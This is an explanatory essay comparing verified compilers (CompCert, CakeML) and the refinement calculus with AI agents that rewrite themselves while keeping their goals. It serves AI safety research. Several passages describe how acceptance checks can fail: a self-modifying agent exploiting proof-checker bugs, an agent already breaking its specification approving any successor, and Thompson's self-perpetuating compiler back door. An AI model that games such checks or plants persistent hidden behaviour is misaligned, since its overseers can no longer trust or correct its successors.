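# Verified compilation as a model for self-modification that preserves goals

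## What is a verified compiler, and why compare it with an AI that rewrites itself?

A verified compiler is a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run, and that comes with a machine-checked proof that the translated program does only what the original allowed. A self-modifying agent is an AI system that replaces its own code, perhaps thousands of times. Both replace one program with another, and the agent has to preserve its goal in the process, much as the compiler has to preserve a program's behaviour. Since the early 2000s, a handful of researchers have asked whether the methods that work for compilers could also work for agents.

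### Programs, compilers and proofs

People write programs as source code, which is fairly readable text in a programming language such as C. A processor runs only machine code, a long series of numbers that encode tiny operations, such as adding two values or moving one into memory. A compiler translates source code into machine code. Most compilers also optimise the program, which means they change it to make it faster or smaller. For example, a compiler may replace multiplying a number by two with adding the number to itself, or remove a calculation whose result is never used.

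Every such rearrangement can introduce an error. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, notes that compilers have bugs despite intensive testing, and that the worst bugs silently turn a correct source program into a faulty executable. For everyday software the damage is limited, because testers run the compiled program and should find the compiler's mistakes as well as the programmer's. But engineers of safety-critical software may have proved, with great effort, that their source code is correct, and a compiler bug can void that proof because the computer runs the compiled program rather than the source code.

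Proving a compiler correct requires a precise definition of "correct", and that definition relies on semantics. The semantics of a programming language is a mathematical definition of what each program in it does when it runs. The parts of a run that the semantics covers are called the program's observable behaviour. They typically include the inputs and outputs, whether the program ever finishes and whether it hits an error. They usually exclude running time and memory use, so the compiler is free to improve both. A compiler preserves semantics if the compiled program shows only observable behaviour that the source program allowed. A source program may allow more than one behaviour because some languages leave choices open. C, for instance, often does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so the compiler may pick one.

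In a formal proof, each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of some logic, so a fairly simple program, called a proof checker, can confirm the whole proof. Formal proofs about compilers are far too long to write by hand, so people use a proof assistant, an interactive program in which a human supplies the strategy and the software fills in and checks the small steps. Leroy's team wrote most of CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq) and proved there that the compiler preserves semantics. By Leroy's definition, a verified compiler must either report an error or produce code that preserves semantics, so a compiler that rejects every program is verified too, although useless. The theorem rules out silent mistakes, but ordinary testing is needed to check whether the compiler handles the programs people care about.

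What remains to be trusted once the proof is done? Kanabar (2023), in *Verified compilation of a purely functional language to a realistic machine semantics*, counts it among the attractions of compiler verification that users need to have faith only in a minimal trusted computing base. Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, a dissertation on the verified compiler for a language called CakeML, lists what people usually have to take on trust when someone calls software "verified":

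- the path to execution, meaning the compiler, the operating system and the hardware;
- the method of verification, meaning the logic and the software that checks the proofs;
- the assumption that the properties proved mean what their authors think they mean.

Security engineers call the first two items the "trusted computing base". For an agent the last item matters at least as much, so here "trusted base" means all three, or everything that must be right for a proof to hold for the running system. Kumar's own compiler shows how small the first two can be made. Its proof reaches down to the machine code, and the parts it doesn't cover are the hardware, the operating system, the theorem prover, a start-up program of about thirty lines of C, and the ordinary compiler that translates that program. The last item does not shrink in this way. As *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* explains,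 a proof closes the gap between a specification (a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable) and its implementation, but leaves open the gap between the specification and the world.

### An agent that builds its successor

Self-modification is easier to analyse as a relation between two agents than as a change to one. In an interview with Creighton (2019), *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Kumar, by then at DeepMind, describes a "parent" agent and the "child" into which it modifies itself. The parent's total effect on the world includes whatever its descendants do. Before the parent installs the child as its successor, a procedure called the acceptance check has to decide whether it may.

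A goal is what an agent's choices are meant to bring about. The designers of an agent that controls the cooling in a vaccine store might write its goal as a specification, such as "keep the store between 2 and 8 degrees", or as a utility function, which scores every possible outcome and so also ranks the outcomes that miss the target. The agent keeps its goal through a rewrite if its successor's choices still aim at the same thing, even if the successor's code looks nothing like the old code. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* describes the problem as building an agent that pursues some goal rationally, is willing to modify itself, and with very high probability goes on pursuing the same goal afterwards.

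Kumar argues in the interview that this problem is largely independent of what the goal is, because much of the difficulty is in building an agent that reliably does *something* and keeps doing it as it becomes more capable. Similarly, CompCert translates a pointless program as faithfully as a good one. This separation lets engineers work on faithful rewriting while others debate which goals to preserve. It assumes, however, that someone can write the goal down. For programs, the language's semantics already defines the behavior to preserve.

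### From computer chips to self-compiling compilers

One of the earliest remarks on the subject was a warning in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky imagined an AI that improves itself by deduction and maintains an invariant, a property that every permitted rewrite keeps true. He wrote that the programmers could fail by building such a system without the technical understanding to choose an invariant that does what they think it does.

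Yudkowsky (2006) made the positive argument two years later, in a draft chapter for the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky replied to people who held that a powerful AI would simply edit away any constraint in its own code, arguing that being able to change one's motives is no reason to want to. The chapter then addressed a harder worry, that the AI might intend to keep its goal but make a mistake in the rewrite. Chip designers face a similar risk. They cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors once it has shipped, so they prove the design valid. A human chooses the intermediate results, a complex theorem prover generates the detailed steps, and a simple verifier checks them. Engineers can therefore trust a proof with ten billion steps as fully as one with ten. Humans checking a proof that long would miss an error somewhere, and the theorem provers of 2006 could not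 produce such a proof alone because there were too many possible proofs to search. Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI might be able both to invent large changes and to verify them with extreme reliability, and so remain "knowably stable in its goals" through a large number of self-modifications.

Suppose that testing can reduce the chance of a catastrophic mistake to one in a thousand per rewrite, and that the mistakes are independent. After a thousand rewrites, the chance that at least one has gone wrong is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent. Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that proofs are as strong as their axioms, and that if the axioms are true, there is no significant further chance of failure at each step. Risk remains in the trusted base, where a false axiom or a faulty checker can spoil every rewrite at once. Yudkowsky also limited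 the claim to certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of development, carried out inside the highly deterministic environment of a computer chip, and conceded that the mathematics was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work".

Ramana Kumar worked on verified compilers before studying self-modifying agents. *CakeML* (2014), by Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, presents a system that reads programs in a substantial subset of the language Standard ML, compiles and runs them, and provably prints only results that the semantics permits. In a dissertation, Kumar then had the compiler translate itself. Kumar's project on self-modifying agents began soon afterwards. Its summary, *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016), sets a strict standard: an agent should modify itself only if it knows that the change is an improvement, which requires, at a minimum, that it can trust the modified agent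 to take only safe actions.

*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017), which builds partly on CakeML, describes an agent for Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. A sophisticated, untrusted "suggester" proposes an action along with a proof that the action is no worse than some default. A small, trustworthy "verifier" checks the proof, and if the check fails, the agent takes the default action. Compiler writers know this arrangement well. Leroy describes an unverified optimiser whose output is checked by a verified validator. If the validator cannot confirm the new version, the optimiser returns the original code.

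The team did not finish the Botworld agent. Kumar and Fallenstein estimated that it would take another four person-years, on top of more than 25 that had gone into the tools it needed. At the time, CakeML programs could not compile and run new code while running, which would be useful for an agent that installs new code. Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, including Kumar, have since added a verified way to do this in *Cakes That Bake Cakes*. According to Norrish (2026), in *Separate Compilation for a Verified Compiler*, the CakeML compiler still has to be given a program's entire text at once and cannot compile a library separately for later reuse.

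### Chlipala's test case

Adam Chlipala, who builds verified compilers, has turned the comparison into a concrete research challenge. Chlipala (2026), in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, asks for a compiler that meets three requirements:

1. It can compile itself.
2. It applies parallel computing on the scale of today's deep learning to make better decisions about the code it produces.
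3. It comes with a formal proof that it meets its functional requirements, and also whatever nonfunctional requirements turn out to matter.

Existing compilers meet the first requirement only in part. CompCert translates C but is itself written in the language of Rocq, so it cannot compile itself, whereas CakeML can. The second requirement goes beyond what existing verified compilers do. Their searches through the possible programs have so far been fairly limited, while engineers who tune software for AI training try many designs because the problems are too hard to solve directly. Chlipala expects that any system that does such work well will need wide search, and that wide search will need parallel hardware. The third requirement covers matters such as secrecy, which a compiler can violate even when all its outputs are correct.

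Chlipala focuses on compilers mainly because their standard of correctness is unusually obvious and they have helped to improve themselves for decades. They also matter economically, since better compilers mean fewer data centres for the same AI workload, and a faulty research compiler is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Compilers also provide an example of a hidden purpose that survives replacement. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a back door when it compiles a certain program, and inserts the code for both behaviours when it compiles a new version of itself. Once the altered compiler is in place, its author can delete the evidence from the source code and the back door will persist.

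Chlipala also draws a more general rule from this work: designers should write a menu of fully determined behaviours, all of them safe, and let the system choose exactly one, so that it "gets to surprise us exactly once". In Chlipala's example, every option respects human rights, but the options differ in factory design. People know roughly how to write such a menu for compilers, but nobody knows how to write one for human rights, and the rule doesn't help with that. Success with the compiler would therefore be good evidence about proof and search under repeated self-improvement, but weak evidence about specifying goals, because the specification is easy for compilers.

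### Where the comparison fits and where it strains

The correspondence runs as follows.

| Compilation | Self-modification | What the pairing assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Source program | Current agent | The agent's code has a precise meaning |
| Compiled program | Successor | The code may change completely |
| Semantics | Goal | Someone has defined the goal as exactly as a programming language |
| Compiler proof | Permission to self-modify | The acceptance check installs nothing without a valid proof |

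The first problem with the comparison is in the third row. Semantic preservation keeps behaviour the same, but a self-improving agent changes itself in order to behave better. If the vaccine-store agent's successor ran the compressor at the same times as its parent, there would be little point in building it.

Suppose a compiler always produces the same output for the same source code, and it compiles itself. The new executable will translate every program exactly as its source code prescribes, though it may do so faster than the old one. If it compiles that source code again, it will produce the same machine code, bit for bit, so the improvement stops after one round. Further progress needs either a new translation method in the source code or a search that finds better programs when more computing power is available. Either way, the new compiler gives different outputs from the old one.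 Both still share a specification, which requires every program they produce to be a correct translation.

Leroy illustrates this looser standard with a program that prints 7 and is replaced by one that prints 11. The behaviour has changed, but the new program still meets the specification "print a prime number". CompCert's proof establishes the stricter property that behaviour is preserved, which has the advantage of covering every specification at once, including ones that nobody has written yet. An agent that wants to improve has to give up that advantage and name the specification it is keeping. This is manageable for a compiler, but for AI, Kumar and Fallenstein judged in 2017 that most proofs were premature because the specifications were still unclear.

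## What exactly does a verified compiler preserve?

CompCert's proof compares the observable behaviour of a source program, S, with that of the compiled program, C. Leroy writes S ⇓ B to mean that S can run with behaviour B. A behaviour consists of a trace and an outcome. The trace lists every call the program makes to the outside world, such as reading a sensor or printing a number, with the values sent and the value returned. The outcome is that the program stops with an exit code, runs forever, or "goes wrong", which means it does something the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

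A program can have many behaviours, because its inputs vary and the language may leave some choices open. "Preserving semantics" can therefore mean different things, depending on which behaviours of C have to match which behaviours of S. Leroy defines seven versions. In the formulas, ∀B means "for every behaviour B", Wrong is the set of behaviours that go wrong, Safe(S) means that no behaviour of S is in Wrong, and S ⊨ Spec means that every behaviour of S satisfies the specification Spec.

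| Property | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | ∀B: S ⇓ B ⇔ C ⇓ B | S and C have exactly the same behaviours |
| Backward simulation | ∀B: C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B | C does nothing that S could not have done |
| Backward simulation for safe programs | Safe(S) ⇒ (∀B: C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B) | The same, but only if S can never go wrong |
| Forward simulation | ∀B: S ⇓ B ⇒ C ⇓ B | C can do everything that S could do |
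| Forward simulation for safe programs | ∀B ∉ Wrong: S ⇓ B ⇒ C ⇓ B | C can do everything that S could do without going wrong |
| Preservation of a specification | S ⊨ Spec ⇒ C ⊨ Spec | If S meets the specification, so does C |
| Preservation of safety | Safe(S) ⇒ Safe(C) | If S can never go wrong, neither can C |

### Why compilers need the weaker properties

Bisimulation is the strongest property, and ordinary compilers violate it. Suppose a C source program S adds the results of two functions, one of which prints "a" while the other prints "b". The language doesn't fix which function runs first, so S can print either "ab" or "ba". The compiler has to pick an order. If it picks the first, the compiled code C can only print "ab". Backward simulation still holds because S could also print "ab". This property lets a compiler remove possible behaviours but not add new ones, which is the simplest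 case of what computer scientists call refinement.

Even backward simulation rules out some harmless optimisations. Suppose S divides 10 by y, never uses the result, and prints "done". If y is zero, S goes wrong at the division. An optimiser deletes the unused division, so C prints "done", which S could not do. Leroy therefore restricts backward simulation to safe source programs, and the programmer must establish that S is safe by a separate proof or analysis.

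The restriction is large. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard and describes a case from Google's Native Client, software that confines untrusted code. A routine cleanup of the source left an expression that shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places. The standard doesn't define the result of such a shift, so the compiler was translating correctly when it turned a safety check into an instruction that does nothing.

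The theorem in CompCert's current manual is slightly stronger than backward simulation for safe programs. The behaviour of C must "improve on" one that the source S allows. C either does exactly what S could have done, or repeats the trace of S up to the point where S goes wrong, after which it may do anything. Suppose a broken sensor reports 900 degrees, and the vaccine-store agent's code reads past the end of a table when it looks up the compressor setting. The agent's successor may do anything from then on and still count as a faithful translation. This is probably most likely to happen in situations that the designers didn't foresee.

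All seven properties also depend on the written semantics. Leroy's semantics assumes infinite memory, for example, so it doesn't describe what happens when a real machine runs out. *Pyrosome* (Jamner, Kammer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two programs stop being equivalent because the language grows. The first program takes a function f and an input x, calls f on "false", ignores the result, and returns f(x). The second just returns f(x). In a language where every function finishes and has no side effects, the extra call makes no difference. Once the language allows functions that call themselves, f might loop forever on "false", so the first program would hang where the second returns an answer. An optimiser that removed the extra call would preserve behaviour before the change but not after it. Similarly, an agent that gains new abilities might have to recheck proofs about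 its older code.

### How a simulation proof works

Leroy proves forward simulation by following the two programs side by side. Here an optimiser has replaced a multiplication with an addition and deleted a line whose result nobody uses:

| Source step | Compiled step | What the two runs share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| read x | read x | the value of x |
| y := x × 2 | y := x + x | the values of x and y |
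| z := x − 1 | (none) | the values of x and y |
| print y | print y | the whole trace: x came in, 2x went out |

The proof proceeds as follows:

1. Define when a state of the source run matches a state of the compiled run. A state is the current position in the program together with the values of its variables. Here, two states match if they are at corresponding lines and agree on x and y. They need not agree on z, because no later line reads it.
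2. Check that the starting states match. No variable has a value yet, so they do.
3. Check that matching survives each step. Whenever the source takes a step from a matching pair of states, the compiled program must be able to take zero or more steps that produce the same trace and lead to another matching pair. For the second line, this follows from x × 2 = x + x.
4. Check that when the source program has finished, the compiled program has finished too, with the same exit code.

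Induction on the number of steps shows that every complete run of the source corresponds to a run of the compiled program with the same trace and ending. The argument covers every possible x without anyone having to run either program.

The words "zero or more" in the third step create a problem. If S enters an empty loop that never ends, each turn could match zero steps of C, so the states would match forever while S runs and C stays in one place. Leroy calls this "infinite stuttering" and rules it out by attaching a measure to each state of S. The measure must fall whenever S moves and C doesn't, and it cannot fall forever. In the example, it could be 1 just before the deleted line and 0 everywhere else.

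Most of the ingenuity in a simulation proof goes into defining when a state of the source program matches a state of the compiled one. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy illustrates this with register allocation, in which the compiler assigns a program's variables to registers, the processor's few fast storage slots. Two variables can share a register if the program never needs both at once. Leroy's first, naive condition, that every variable always equals the contents of its register, would forbid sharing. The correct condition requires a variable to equal its register's contents only while a later instruction might still read that variable. A simulation proof for an agent would need a similar correspondence between the agent's internal states and its successor's, which would presumably be harder to find the more their designs differ.

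A proof about a compiler has to cover every source program, so it covers each kind of expression and instruction instead of individual programs. Course slides from the French research institute IRISA show this for arithmetic on a machine that keeps intermediate results on a stack. To compile a sum, the compiler emits code for the first part, then code for the second, then an "add" instruction. The proof shows that if each part's code correctly puts its value on top of the stack, "add" replaces the two values with their sum.

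CompCert's proof does this for 15 successive passes, each of which makes one kind of change. If the first pass preserves the source's behaviour and the second preserves the behaviour of the first pass's output, the two together preserve the source's behaviour, so the 15 proofs combine into one theorem. In 2009 the formal development was 42,000 lines long, with 76 percent of the lines used for the correctness proof, and had taken about three person-years. Such work now takes less effort. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported CompCert to another proof assistant, Lean, in six weeks, although they had the original proofs to work from.

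### From forward to backward simulation

Forward simulation is easier to prove than backward simulation because the proof can follow the source program's execution. On its own, though, it allows the compiled program to have behaviours that the source lacks. If the source only prints "done", a compiled program that usually prints "done" but occasionally erases the disk can still do everything the source could do. Leroy rules this out by proving separately that the compiled program is deterministic, meaning it has only one behaviour in a given environment.

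Forward simulation implies backward simulation for safe programs when C has only one behaviour. Suppose S is safe and C ⇓ B. S must have at least one behaviour, B′, which doesn't go wrong because S is safe. By forward simulation, C ⇓ B′. Since C has only one behaviour, B and B′ are the same, so S ⇓ B.

A processor running a single thread makes no random choices of its own, but its inputs come from outside. Leroy models the outside world as a function W. Given the name of a call and the values the program sends, W determines the reply and a new world W′, which handles the next call. Each reply can therefore depend on everything the program has sent so far. The model also covers chance events, because the theorem holds for every W and we can treat the result of each coin toss as already fixed in W.

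However, the reply must depend only on the calls. A vaccine store warms up while its controller is computing, so a slower controller that makes the same calls will read a higher temperature. The theorem still guarantees that the compiled controller responds to any given series of readings in a way the source controller could have, but not that the two will get the same readings.

### Keeping the specification but changing the behaviour

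In Leroy's prime-number example, the source program S prints 7 and the compiled program C prints 11. Both outputs are prime, so compilation preserves the specification, but backward simulation fails because S could never print 11.

The freedom to change the output lasts only until the specification changes. If the user changes the specification to "print a prime below 10", S still meets it but C doesn't, and someone has to redo the proof for every earlier rewrite. Backward simulation for safe programs avoids this because it preserves every specification that rules out going wrong. If S meets such a specification, S is safe, so every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S and therefore acceptable.

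The converse is also true. For a safe program S, let the specification be "do something that S could have done". S meets it trivially, and C meets it only if backward simulation holds. So for safe programs, preserving every specification is equivalent to backward simulation. An agent that wants its successor to do anything new therefore has to choose which specifications to keep.

Preservation also depends on S meeting the specification. If S prints 8, it violates Spec, so the formula S ⊨ Spec ⇒ C ⊨ Spec is true whatever C prints. This is not a problem for Leroy's users, who verify the source separately. But if an agent already violated its specification and checked only this implication before accepting a successor, it could install any successor. To prevent this, either the check would have to establish C ⊨ Spec directly or someone would have to verify the first agent.

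Preservation of safety is the special case in which the specification only forbids going wrong. It has been important in the history of compilers because it carries over the guarantee that a program never misuses memory. But it does little to preserve a goal, since it allows a compiler to turn a program that prints 7 into one that prints nothing and stops.

### Three ways to certify a rewrite

Leroy compares three ways to obtain a guarantee about compiled code, which differ in what someone has to prove and when. One can verify the compiler, verify a program that checks the compiler's output, or have the compiler supply a proof with each output.

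**Verifying the compiler.** Engineers prove once that whenever the compiler produces C from S, the chosen property holds between them, so users don't have to check each compilation. Users still have to trust the semantics of both languages, the proof assistant and the tools that turn the compiler's verified source code into an executable. Leroy considers the semantics perhaps the most delicate of these, because it has to agree with the language standard and with common programming practice. An agent built this way would have a fixed set of rewriting methods that people had proved in advance. It could apply them repeatedly without a new proof, but could not adopt a new method until someone proved it.

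**Verifying a validator.** The compiler can be any program, and a separate validator compares S with C after each run. Engineers prove that whenever the validator returns "true", the property holds. Users trust the same things as before, but the proof now covers the validator instead of the compiler. CompCert does this for the hardest part of register allocation, where a good assignment is difficult to find but easy to check for conflicts between variables. Because the general problem is undecidable, any such validator must reject some correct translations.

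This approach would let an agent search for successors by any means, including learned components that nobody understands. *DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the advantage with a decompiler that reconstructs C source from code compiled by CompCert. The decompiler has to guess information that compilation removed, so untrusted analyses propose reconstructions and verified validators accept or reject them. Given the type of every function, it reconstructed all 3,173 test cases. It succeeded on 59.2 percent of 3,164 cases when it had to infer the types itself. Adding checked suggestions from the target platform and from IDA, a widely used decompiler with no correctness guarantee, raised this to 76.1 percent, and further improvements and longer searches brought it to 82.4 percent. The validators stayed the same throughout, so these gains did not require trusting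 anything new.

However, connecting untrusted code to verified code needs care. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, point out that Coq treats an outside helper as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input. A real helper may keep a counter and return a different output the second time. They construct a small program that returns "false" even though Coq proves it will return "true". They think this is unlikely to affect CompCert, but say it isn't obvious that it can't.

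In proof-carrying code, the compiler delivers the compiled program C with a formal proof that C meets some specification, and the recipient runs a proof checker on it. The recipient needs to trust the checker, the semantics of the target language and the specification, but not the compiler or its author. In practice the specification has usually been something simple, such as memory safety. A variant called credible compilation supplies a proof that C preserves the behaviour of the source program S. An agent using this approach could use any argument the logic allows, but it would have to find a new proof for each successor, as in the Botworld design.

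The proof checker then has to reject every invalid proof that the agent's search produces. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that Coq has had about one critical bug a year. They are not very worried, because CompCert's designers would not exploit such a bug deliberately and are very unlikely to exploit one by accident without anyone noticing. This reasoning applies poorly to self-modifying agents, because a system that tries millions of candidate proofs and keeps whatever passes could exploit a bug unintentionally.

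### Evidence from testing

Compiler verification has had an unusually direct test. Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, and used it for three years to look for compiler bugs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. Since every Csmith program has only one correct output, any difference meant at least one compiler was wrong.

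"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" covers more than 325 previously unknown bugs, which were reported to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Most of the bugs were in the two leading open-source compilers, with 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release.

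CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. Six were in its front end, which reads C source and prepares it for the verified passes. The front end had no proof at that time. One of these bugs made the compiler treat a comparison of signed numbers as unsigned, so a function returned 0 instead of 1. Two others came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, CompCert produced instructions that don't exist, and the assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, rejected them. The team had found errors in the optimising middle part of every other compiler, but found none of them in CompCert's. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, the team tested the early-2011 version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code.

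This is strong evidence that the proof prevents the errors it covers. We can infer less from it about the rest of C, because Csmith was designed to avoid undefined behaviour and so tested CompCert only on the safe programs to which the theorem fully applies. Csmith also didn't generate floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

Several later bugs were also in parts of CompCert that the proof assumes are correct. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions an instruction that CompCert printed with its parts in the wrong order, and two whose formal descriptions omitted the fact that they overwrite certain registers. Monniaux and Boulmé describe another case, in which a program defined two arrays with the same name and took the size of the inner one, which was 4. CompCert used the outer array instead and returned 3. No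 proof about the later passes could have caught this, because they correctly compiled the wrong program they were given.

Engineers who rely on CompCert take these limits into account. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants. The system's developers compile its safety software with CompCert and strictly avoid the compiler's unproved extensions.

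## Can a successor act and think differently and still serve the same goal?

To improve, an agent needs a way to prove that its successor meets a specification even when the successor does something its parent would never have done. The refinement calculus gives programmers such a method. It is a set of rules for turning a specification into working code in small steps, each of which preserves every earlier guarantee. It grew out of a method that Edsger Dijkstra published in the 1970s for calculating what a program guarantees. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) credits Ralph-Johan Back and Carroll Morgan with extending Dijkstra's method to specifications.

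### Specifications as programs

*On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) adds one new statement to an ordinary programming language. It has the form [pre, post] and means "if pre holds now, finish in a state where post holds". A developer can write it wherever code is still missing and replace it with code later. The unfinished text still counts as a program, although no computer can run it yet.

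To compare such programs, we need to know what each one guarantees. The weakest precondition of a program S for a condition q, written wp(S, q), is the set of starting states from which S is certain to finish in a state that satisfies q. *Programming interfaces and basic topology* (2009) calls q the "goal predicate", the condition one would like to bring about. If S adds 3 to x and q is "x is at least 10", then wp(S, q) is "x is at least 7". When T runs after S, we work backwards from q. We first find the states from which T is certain to achieve q, then the states from which S is certain to finish in one of those, so wp(S; T, q) = wp(S, wp(T, q)).

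Specifications have weakest preconditions too. From a state where pre holds, the specification [pre, post] guarantees q if every state that satisfies post also satisfies q. For example, "set x to a whole number from 0 to 9" guarantees that x will end up below 20, but not that it will equal 3.

Program T refines program S, written S ⊑ T, when wp(S, q) is contained in wp(T, q) for every condition q. This means that, from any starting state, T guarantees every result that S guarantees. *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) gives the example of a specification that sets x to any number from 0 to 9. "Set x to 3" refines it, and so does "set x to 3 or 7". Morgan and colleagues prove that a program meets a specification exactly when the program refines the specification. S can therefore be the goal itself, whereas Leroy's simulation properties compare one program with another.

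Back and von Wright read a specification as a contract between two agents. A client wants some result, and a subcontractor makes whatever choices the contract leaves open. Since the client cannot influence those choices, the contract guarantees a result only if every permitted choice leads to it. Back and von Wright therefore call the subcontractor "the demon", though it need not be hostile and may only have other priorities. People who write a goal for an AI are in the client's position, so they should be willing to accept every way of meeting that goal. Chlipala's menu of safe behaviours is based on the same idea.

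Refinement can remove a program's choices, and it can also define results for inputs where the program guaranteed nothing. In an example from Morgan and colleagues, program P may halve x if x is even and may divide x by three if x is a multiple of three. Program Q halves even numbers and divides all others by three, rounding down. Given 6, P may produce 3 or 2, while Q always produces 3. Given 7, P guarantees nothing, while Q produces 2. Q refines P, and would still do so if it produced 1,000 for 7, just as a compiled program may do anything once its source goes wrong.

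### Long chains and separate parts

Refinement is transitive because a guarantee that every step preserves also holds after the whole series, as with CompCert's successive passes. Back and von Wright use this to derive programs through a chain of refinements, S₀ ⊑ S₁ ⊑ … ⊑ Sₙ, where S₀ is the specification and Sₙ is executable code. Each step needs its own proof, but nobody has to compare S₀ with Sₙ directly.

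Developers can also refine one part of a program without looking at the rest. Suppose a program runs A and then B, and B′ refines B. For any final condition q, B′ reaches q from every state where B would have, and perhaps from others. If A followed by B guaranteed q, then A always ended in one of the states where B reaches q, so A followed by B′ guarantees q too. Morgan and colleagues prove this for sequences, conditional statements and loops. An agent built from these could replace its route planner with a refinement of it without redoing the proofs about its other components.

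The result does not hold for every way of combining programs. Morgan shows that it fails when a program substitutes one variable name for another in a component's text, because two components with identical guarantees can behave differently after the substitution. An agent that reads its own code may have a similar problem, since a refined component has different text even though its guarantees are at least as strong.

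The calculus also contains specifications that no program can meet, which Morgan calls miracles. The most extreme, "finish in a state where false is true", refines every program. A design mistake can introduce a miracle. Suppose a developer wants x to end as 0 and decides that the last line will copy y into x. The code before that line must then make y equal 0, but the developer has permitted it to change only x. The refinement proof succeeds, but the missing code is impossible to write. Morgan accepts that such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time, because allowing miracles makes the method easier to use. An agent that approves a plan for its successor before writing all the code would run the same risk, so the acceptance check should examine finished programs.

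Back and von Wright's basic definitions describe programs that eventually stop, but a controller runs indefinitely. *Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (Preoteasa and Tripakis, 2014) extends the calculus by replacing final states with whole histories of outputs. One then asks which histories of inputs lead to a desired history of outputs, rather than which starting states lead to a desired final state. The specification can then include requirements such as "after every reading above 8 degrees, the compressor eventually starts". *A Framework for Automated and Certified Refinement Steps* (2011) describes how earlier researchers encoded the calculus in the theorem prover HOL, so that software can check each step of a proof.

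### Three actions and one goal

Suppose an agent can take one of three actions, which are worth 4, 11 and 15. Its goal is to choose an action worth at least 10. The agent picks 11 and wants to install a successor that picks 15.

Refinement depends on which conditions each program guarantees. With three possible results, a condition is just a list of acceptable ones. The goal allows both 11 and 15, so it guarantees only the conditions that accept both. There are two of these, "11 or 15" and "any of the three". The agent guarantees every condition that accepts 11, and the successor every condition that accepts 15. Some of the conditions are as follows:

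| Condition on the result | Goal | Agent (picks 11) | Successor (picks 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| Exactly 11 | not guaranteed | guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Exactly 15 | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | guaranteed |

Both programs guarantee everything the goal requires, so both refine it. Neither refines the other, because the agent guarantees "exactly 11" and the successor guarantees "exactly 15". An acceptance check that compares the successor with the agent's behaviour will reject the improvement, while a check against the goal will accept it. Both checks reject a successor that picks 4.

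A check against the goal also accepts the reverse change, from 15 back to 11. The goal requires only "at least 10", and the calculus does not rank the results that meet it. The designers could raise the requirement after each rewrite, first to "at least 11" and then to "at least 15". Each new specification refines the one before, so by transitivity every later successor still meets the original goal. However, the designers can never lower the requirement again. If the action worth 15 later becomes unavailable, the specification becomes a miracle, which no successor can satisfy.

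### From pass marks to utilities

Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan extended the calculus to programs that involve chance. They replace the condition q with a function E that gives each final state a score of zero or more. They call E an "expectation", but it plays the role of a utility function. The weakest precondition becomes the average score that the program guarantees from each starting state. *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (2020) explains that a yes-or-no condition can be written as a function that scores 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so the new calculus contains Dijkstra's as a special case.

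The rules for calculating wp(S, E) are short:

- If S flips a coin and runs A with probability p and B otherwise, the score is p × wp(A, E) + (1 − p) × wp(B, E).
- If S leaves the choice between A and B open, the score is the lower of wp(A, E) and wp(B, E).
- If S crashes or never finishes, the score is 0.

Under the last rule, designers who use the calculus cannot specify that an outcome is worse than a crash, because no score can be negative. McIver and Morgan's original version also requires E to have an upper limit, but later versions do not.

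*An expectation transformer approach to predicate abstraction and data independence* (2010) defines refinement for this setting: P ⊑ Q when wp(P, E) ≤ wp(Q, E) for *every* function E. If two programs always finish and leave no choices open, this definition requires them to produce every outcome equally often. When E is 1 for one outcome and 0 for all others, Q must produce that outcome at least as often as P does. The same is true for every outcome, and each program's probabilities add up to 1, so Q can't produce any outcome more often than P. Requiring a successor to be "no worse for every possible utility function" therefore brings back the standard that ruled out the improvement from 11 to 15, because one possible utility function values only 11.

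A self-improving agent needs the weaker standard, "no worse for this utility function". Kumar and Fallenstein's Botworld design used a standard of this kind when it compared an action with a default. The choice of function then matters a great deal. Consider a second candidate that takes the action worth 15 with probability 0.7 and the action worth 4 otherwise. Each column below is the average score under a different utility function:

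| Program | Average worth | Chance of at least 10 | Chance of exactly 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Successor: 15 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble: 15 or 4 | 11.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

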